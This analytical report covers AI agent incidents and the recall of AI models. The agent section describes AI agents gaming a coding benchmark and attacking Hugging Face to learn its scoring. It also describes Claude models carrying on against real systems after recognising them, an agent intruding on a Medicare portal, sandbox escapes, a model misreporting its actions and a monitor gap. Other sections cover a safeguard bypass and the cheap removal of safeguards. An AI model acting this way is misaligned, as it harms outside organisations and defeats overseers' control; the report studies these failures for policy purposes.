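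The test was part of the cause. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original instead and received a high score.

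OpenAI let outsiders study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

They also corrected the early explanation that the agents were stealing answers. Within hours, the agents could produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the scoring system to check how they got their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

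This is good evidence about the agents' motives but weaker evidence about OpenAI. The company set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore rests on OpenAI's own report, which is unflattering to the company. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

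### Three organisations and one testing partner

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April.

The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into an invented company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, the invented company shared its name with a real website, and the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that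 15 real systems ran.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

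Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it was able to reach had noticed the incidents, although the evidence was in Anthropic's files. Somebody reading 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one of the six. When Anthropic searched all the runs, it found the incidents within two days. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It also temporarily halted some training and strengthened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

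On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the same conditions: a misconfigured environment, models that had been told they had no internet access, and an invented target whose name matched a real domain. Two competing developers had used the same supplier, so mistakes in the supplier's test environments affected both.

### Australia's Medicare portal

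In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". This sounds more like a training or testing task than a customer's request.

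The delay angered the Australian government more than the scale of the damage did. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September. The national cyber security centre heard on 15 September, and the public on 24 September. At least ten weeks passed between the breach and the first warning to its victim. Anthropic, by comparison, had warned its victims within three days of finding out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". He also said the investigation would examine why his own government's systems had missed the intrusion.

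### September's pause and the model that stayed inside

OpenAI's new controls were tested within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, reporting OpenAI's account at the time, dated the incident to 20 September, while NDTV later gave 2 September.

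The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. A model had again reached the internet without permission, but this time OpenAI noticed before the incident became an attack on another company.

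Outsiders have not confirmed that the new protections hold. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

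GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release, is the only case here in which testing stopped a faulty model before it reached the public. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Mowshowitz, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. In August, OpenAI had said that staying within a task's permissions was a training priority. The successor's worse performance on this point is evidence that improvements in one model don't necessarily carry over to the next. That OpenAI caught the problem also suggests that its tests for this fault had become useful. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

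### A flaw in Brotli and an accidental gift

The break-out exercise in September also clearly benefited outsiders. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, widely used data compression software, that attackers could have used to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. This benefit came from deliberate testing, though, and did not require releasing a model.

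In the training contest, OpenAI's model made a public post against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries credit it. The behaviour that led to this useful result also made OpenAI pause the model. GPT-2 is still the clearest case of a staged public release that turned up little harm, but it was a far weaker system.

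### Did real use reveal what tests had missed?

The GPT-4o update and the long-running model both support OpenAI's claim that laboratory tests miss problems. The GPT-4o case is weaker support because expert testers had sensed the problem before launch and OpenAI had researchers working on related faults. It could have caught the flattery by giving its own staff's judgment more weight.

The long-running model showed behaviour that appears only over hours of work, which tests built for shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal. OpenAI also found that better results on the tests it had built from these failures led to safer behaviour in use. This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, but a limited group inside the company was enough to find the fault. A prove-first reviewer would add that OpenAI knew the model was meant to run for very long periods and should have tested it that way before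 anyone used it.

OpenAI also failed to apply the lesson across its own work. By July it had seen a model evade restrictions and search for other systems' answers, and had started monitoring that model's sessions. It had applied what it learned to internal use but not to the ExploitGym test, where agents did similar things on a much larger scale without such a monitor.

### The danger in testing

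Models under test harmed Hugging Face and the three victims in Anthropic's case. The September escape began in training, and the Medicare case probably also began before public release. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered any of these cases.

The record could exaggerate the danger of testing compared with release. After July, developers reviewed their test runs, which leave complete transcripts, while a member of the public who misuses a model has a strong reason to hide it. But tests can also be dangerous because testers remove the public version's safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases.

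This is a problem for both approaches because both assume that the test setting is sealed. Iterative deployment treats the early stages as the time when mistakes do the least harm, and the prove-first norm relies on tests for its evidence. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. Better security may not be enough. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who say that stronger controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

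### Who paid for the lessons?

On 20 July OpenAI treated its experience as proof that gradual release works, because limited access had let it find problems before expanding. Five weeks later it called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" that should never have happened, and wrote that it would slow the growth of its models' capabilities when safety required it. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of its models' values, and is cautiously optimistic that better monitoring will deal with them.

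Critics object that these lessons came from incidents that harmed outsiders. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a developer should go ahead with training only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is the laboratory's problem. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until an outside party approves its safeguards.

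Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. He thinks the case is very different if the damage could be unbounded. Requiring OpenAI to pay partly answers Short's objection that Wildavsky left the victims out of his calculations.

So far the known harm to outsiders has been modest, consisting of some compromised private data and credentials and a lot of repair work. But the victims did not choose to take part in these experiments, and several learned of them only because the developer told them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the findings.

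The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case and stage | What tests had shown | Who noticed | Correction and disclosure | Main change | Did the same kind of failure return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 (general access) | Good results; some testers uneasy | Users and OpenAI staff | Rollback about four days after launch; full account on 2 May | Tests for flattery; bad behaviour can block a launch | Not established |
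| Long-running model, 2026 (internal use) | No sign of the fault | OpenAI, through monitoring | Access paused, then restored; account on 20 July | Tests built from the failures; monitoring of whole sessions | Not seriously in the restored model; similar behaviour in ExploitGym |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (testing) | Sandbox had passed its checks; warnings from late May | Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July; public on 21 July | Monitoring of tests; stronger isolation | Yes, in September, on a smaller scale |
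| Anthropic's three organisations, from April 2026 (testing) | Staff believed the models had no internet access | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Victims told on 27 July; public on 30 July | More monitoring; closer checks on suppliers | Similar case with OpenAI's models at the same supplier |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 (probably training or testing) | No public account | OpenAI, in August | Government told on 10 September; public on 24 September | Australian investigation | Similar unauthorised activity at other organisations |
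| Internet access, September 2026 (training) | New controls in place since August | OpenAI | Training paused, then resumed on 1 October | No internet access during frontier training | Itself a repeat of July's problem |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 (before release) | Worse than its predecessor on honesty and permissions | OpenAI's testers | Release cancelled in September | Further training from the same base model | Itself a return of a known fault |
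| Brotli flaw, autumn 2026 (testing) | Not applicable | OpenAI, during its break-out exercise | Public on 23 October | New versions of Brotli | Not applicable; a benefit |

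## Can an AI release be taken back?

OpenAI's argument for gradual release assumes that a developer can correct whatever goes wrong at each step. Other industries have had to withdraw aircraft, cars and reactors from use, and a withdrawal that works needs four things:

1. **Detection.** Someone notices the fault and connects it to the product.
2. **Authority.** Someone has the power to order a withdrawal and is willing to use it.
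3. **Reach.** The order takes effect on every copy in use.
4. **A safe fallback.** Users have something safe to return to.

A developer that still hosts its model can usually meet all four. Once it has published the weights, it loses its reach.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta misread the plane's angle to the oncoming air. MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

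The FAA had certified the aircraft the year before. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA reviewers were still using the smaller figure. MCAS relied on one sensor, which the single-failure criterion for reactors would have ruled out, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had expected pilots to respond quickly but had not tested how they would cope with the many other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

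After the crash the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail control, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, so the agency had evidence as well as the authority to act.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China's regulator was the first national authority to act. The next day it grounded the country's 96 MAX aircraft until the crashes could be explained, because two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the MAX a day later, 135 days after the first crash, and only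 after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had failed in the same way.

Once regulators agreed, grounding the 737 MAX was easy because airlines knew where all 387 aircraft were, and many could fall back on older planes. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event.

### Cars and reactors

Cars are harder to reach because millions of people own them. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and repair the cars for free, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. But owners have to bring the cars in, and many never do. In 2008, Honda began recalling cars with Takata airbags, some of which exploded and sprayed metal at the driver. The Takata recalls eventually covered about 67 million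 inflators in the United States, and some defective ones were still on the road more than fifteen years after the first recall.

Software has made some recalls much faster. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of how their driver-assistance system checked that drivers were paying attention, and sent the fix over the internet. It could do this because it had kept a connection to every car.

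The NRC can order a reactor to shut down at once if public safety requires it, even without an accident. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors shut because engineers had used a computer program that underestimated the stress an earthquake would put on the reactors' pipes. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

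Stopping a reactor doesn't immediately make it safe, because the fuel goes on producing heat. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi had shut down automatically before the tsunami arrived. A plan for recalling an AI model also has to cover what happens after the model is stopped. If a hospital depends on the model to check prescriptions, someone needs to do that work when it is withdrawn.

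### How the four steps apply to AI

| Stage | Who can notice a fault | Who can order a stop | Does the order reach every copy? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Mostly the developer | The developer | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | Pause the work |
| Limited outside access | The developer and its partners | The developer, or a government with legal power | Yes, if partners use a hosted model | An earlier model |
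| General access | Also users and outside researchers | The developer, or a government with legal power | Yes, within hours or days | An earlier model |
| Published weights | Anyone, but nobody sees most private use | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | No | An earlier model, for those willing to switch |

The developer's weak point in the early stages is detection, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

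The fullest plan for withdrawing hosted models is *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They borrow from the way companies respond to cyberattacks, and set out measures that a developer can take after release:

- block particular users or groups of users
- limit how often people can use the model
- switch off a dangerous ability or forbid a particular use
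- shut the model down entirely

This range matters because a developer who can only choose between full access and none will hesitate to act. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to write incident plans beforehand, assign incident response to a dedicated team, and warn customers in their contracts that access may change. They expect commercial pressure to discourage developers from acting, since a shutdown loses revenue and embarrasses the company. Their paper is an untested proposal, and it excludes models with published weights because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions on them.

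### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government forced the withdrawal of a leading AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished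 by News Times (2026).

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). New conversations in Anthropic's own products moved to another model, while requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software failed (Arvutimaailm, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*).

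Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had raised concerns with senior officials, which fits this account.

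The suspension ended in stages:

- **26 June.** Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, judging that they had adequate safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse, and that both sides confirmed the decision.
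- **1 July.** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 around the world.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Outsiders found the weakness within three days of release, Fable 5 was gone within hours of the order, and users could fall back on an older model. It is much less clear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, including a small one, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its main models, so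 no American order could have withdrawn it.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. The claim that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic. A defender of the order could argue that officials were right to stop the model first and investigate afterwards, because they had one worrying report and few people yet depended on a model three days old. China's regulator made a similar choice about the 737 MAX, but only after two crashes, while nobody has reported any harm from the Fable 5 bypass.

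Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling a model over a single narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates such bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. If governments and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have discussed how to score the technique without first having to argue about whether a score was needed.

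### What the law allows

Commerce used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical information leaving the country. Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown describes the order as the first to treat remote access to a model as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was generally not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that typing a question and receiving an answer releases the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

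Commerce could argue that foreign companies might copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. But the essay points out that the same rules generally don't treat compiled programs as controlled in this way, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

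Congress has not given any agency a recall power designed for AI models, comparable to the one for cars. The Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete models, as it did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. Those cases concerned deception and misuse of data, and the agency must first show a breach of consumer law.

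The European Union has a recall power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while recall takes it back from those who already have it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

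The usual route to a recall has several steps. The EU's AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can then demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue before it asks for a measure, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. These steps give a developer much of the process that Anthropic complained it had lacked, but they take longer, and people go on using the model in the meantime.

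In 2026 the European Commission had the authority to recall AI models, but it still depended on the companies to detect incidents. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said when asked about OpenAI's runaway agents that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press (ECO 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

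It may not have authority over every case either. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The power to take a model off the market is of little use if the model escaped before it was put on the market.

### Customers who don't want to give a model back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. In response, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. OpenAI had not originally withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, so the reversal does not prove that it would have given in to protests over a safety recall. But in April 2025 it had rolled back an update to the same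 model because it flattered people, and some users are likely to defend a model that flatters them when the company wants to remove it.

Customers who build a business on a model have more practical objections. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter about the Fable 5 order, according to the Miami Herald. They argued that it took tools from people defending computer systems while attackers could still use open-weight models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. European customers also lost access because of a decision in Washington in which they had no say. Regnier responded at the time that emergency measures should not discriminate, Euronews (2026) reports. A recall does more harm as more people come to rely on a model, so a developer can withdraw it more easily in the first week than a year later.

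Even a perfect recall only prevents further harm. After a developer withdraws a model, an attacker still has the code it wrote, and someone who followed its medical advice has still taken the wrong pills. Switching off the Anthropic model that published a malicious package during a test would not have removed the package from the systems that had already run it.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

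In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta could still refuse new applicants, but it could not retrieve what others had copied. A model with downloadable weights can therefore go from limited to unlimited access without its developer deciding to allow it.

Researchers at Stanford used LLaMA to show that a model's abilities can also spread through its answers. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them, producing a capable chatbot called Alpaca for under $600. The team soon took its public demonstration offline, partly because Alpaca gave false and harmful answers, but others already had the data and the method. Withdrawing OpenAI's model would not have removed the abilities Alpaca had learned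 from it.

People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on further training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in one test. Later researchers tried to train safeguards that would survive such tampering. Qi and colleagues found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to an attack could defeat two of these methods, which had looked strong in their original tests.

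A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance by a search tool. The method has been shown to work only on fairly small models, and it is hard to see how to filter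 out hacking skills without damaging a model's ability to write software.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI treated these results as one reason to publish. Testing the worst version that others could make is the right test for a release that nobody can reverse, although outsiders may later find better training methods.

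### A formula for harm

The cost of a fault that does many separate, similar harms is roughly:

harm = rate × exposure × time to correction

The rate is the number of harms per use, exposure is the number of uses per day, and time to correction is the number of days until the fault stops affecting people. Time to correction includes the days spent noticing the fault, deciding what to do, and carrying out the rollback.

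Suppose a model causes one serious harm per million conversations, and its hosted version handles 30 million conversations a day. It then causes 30 harms a day. If the developer corrects it after four days, it will have caused 120.

The open version has a thirtieth of the use, one million conversations a day, and so causes one harm a day. But nobody can switch it off, so the harm declines only as people lose interest. If use halves every six months, total future use equals about 263 days at the starting level, which causes about 260 harms.

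| Version | Correction | Total harms |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, 30 million conversations a day | After 4 days | 120 |
| Hosted, 30 million conversations a day | After 60 days | 1,800 |
| Open, 1 million conversations a day | None | About 260 |
| Open, 1 million conversations a day | Corrected version after 4 days, which half the users adopt | About 130 |

A hosted model does the most harm if its developer is slow to notice a fault, so being able to withdraw it helps little unless the developer monitors it.

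This comparison understates the harm from the open model because it gives both versions the same rate of harm. Suppose one in a thousand conversations with the open model comes from someone who has removed the safeguards, and one in a thousand of those does serious harm. That adds another harm per million conversations, which doubles the total for the uncorrected open model to more than 500. These users would also never install a corrected version.

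The formula doesn't work for a single catastrophe such as a pandemic, because correcting the model the next day doesn't save people who are already infected.

### The case for open release

The fact that copies can't be recalled also benefits the people who hold them. Nobody could have cut them off on 12 June. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patients' records inside the building, and the supplier can't replace the model with another.

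Publishing weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. They can examine the model's internals, rerun an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and publish unflattering results without fear of losing their accounts. Much of the research on safeguards needs this access. Without Meta's weights, Lermen and colleagues could hardly have measured how cheaply people can remove safeguards. Many outside testers might find a fault sooner than one company's staff, but finding it doesn't help people who keep using the old version.

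Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure how much danger an open model adds to that from hosted models, search engines and other existing tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. This objection is good, and it applies equally to the Fable 5 order if Anthropic's tests were right. It justifies publishing a model whose dangerous abilities are already widely available, but not the first open model to offer a new dangerous ability.

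A developer can get some of the benefits of both hosting a model and releasing its weights by hosting it first and publishing the weights a year or so later. In the meantime, millions of users expose the common faults while the developer can still correct them, and defenders have time to prepare. But the hosted model runs behind classifiers and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks, so the developer still has to test what people could do with the model after removing every safeguard.

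## What evidence would tell learning from drift?

A developer that can withdraw a faulty model within hours may still be drifting, because it could keep making the same mistake and withdrawing the models that result. To tell learning from drift, an observer needs evidence that would differ between the two. Much of what companies offer as proof of learning, such as an apology or a new safety team, would probably appear in either case.

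### Which observations count

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one account is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly helps. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Observation over six months | Chance if the developer is learning | Chance if it is drifting | What it favours |
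|---|---|---|---|
| It pauses work after a public incident | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | Learning, by 1.1 to 1 |
| A failure returns after the developer announced a repair | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | Drift, by 4 to 1 |
| No repaired failure returns | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | Learning, by 1.5 to 1 |
| It cancels a launch over a fault that only its own staff know about | 30 per cent | 5 per cent | Learning, by 6 to 1 |

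Suppose an observer initially thinks learning and drift are equally likely. The pause lowers the observer's probability of drift only from 50 to 47 per cent, because almost any company would pause under press scrutiny. If a repaired failure then returns, the probability of drift rises to 78 per cent. If the company later cancels a launch on its own evidence, it falls to 37 per cent.

The ratios depend on how hard the problem is. If nobody yet knows how to repair a kind of fault, it might return 30 per cent of the time even at a careful company, and its return would favour drift by only 1.3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent. A late disclosure and a repeated failure may both come from one understaffed security team, and would then count as little more than one piece of evidence.

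A company can also learn about one hazard while drifting on another. In July 2026 OpenAI had applied its lessons about evasive agents to internal use but not to its security tests. An observer should therefore judge each hazard separately.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

In 1978 a committee reviewing the NRC's first major study of reactor risk recommended that the agency use the study's methods to analyse near misses. The NRC set up a programme to do this in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. US law requires operators to report failures of safety equipment, and NRC inspectors work at every plant. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) therefore calls compliance with the reporting rule "virtually absolute".

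The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

1. **Screening.** Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each event report with fixed criteria and drop about 85 per cent of them.
2. **Modelling.** An analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that plant and marks the equipment that failed as failed. The rest keeps its usual chance of failing.
3. **Calculation.** The model gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.
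4. **Review.** A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that the NRC classes as a precursor.

The result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what went wrong. If equipment was broken but no event required it, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

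The invented plant has two identical pumps, needs them once in ten years and has no other way to cool the reactor. Suppose inspectors find that one pump could not have started for the past 30 days, for a reason that did not affect the other. The chance that the plant would need the pumps in those 30 days was about 0.8 per cent, and the other pump fails once in 100 attempts, so the fault added about 8 chances in 100,000 of core damage. If the plant had needed the pumps in that month and the working one had started, the event would have counted as 1 chance in 100 of core damage.

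Near misses scored this way count as fractions of an accident. Ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident add up to a tenth of an expected accident, even if the plant has never had one. This partly solves the problem that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. The highest score on its list of significant precursors is 40 per cent, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle. Sattison reports that analysts in the programme's first study searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these, they estimated about 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 23 times the NRC's present benchmark.

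The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scores 1 in 1,000. In April 1978, eleven months before the accident, steam valves failed to close properly at the Three Mile Island reactor that later melted, an event that scores 6 in 1,000. The programme did not exist yet, so both events were scored too late to warn anyone.

A simple count of incidents misleads because incidents differ widely in risk. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten years of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside electricity, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

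The method's main gap is that analysts can score only problems that somebody has noticed. Operators also don't usually have to report the failure of one backup when another is available. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

### Colour ratings and the hole at Davis-Besse

Since 2000 the NRC has also rated plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspectors' findings with figures that operators report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ties the colours of findings to the added probability of core damage:

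| Colour | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more |

The broken pump in the example would rate yellow. Worse ratings commit the NRC to more inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, often criticises the NRC, but its *Reactor Oversight Process* credits the system with rating plants every three months instead of about every two years, and with requiring the agency to respond where the old system mostly allowed it to watch.

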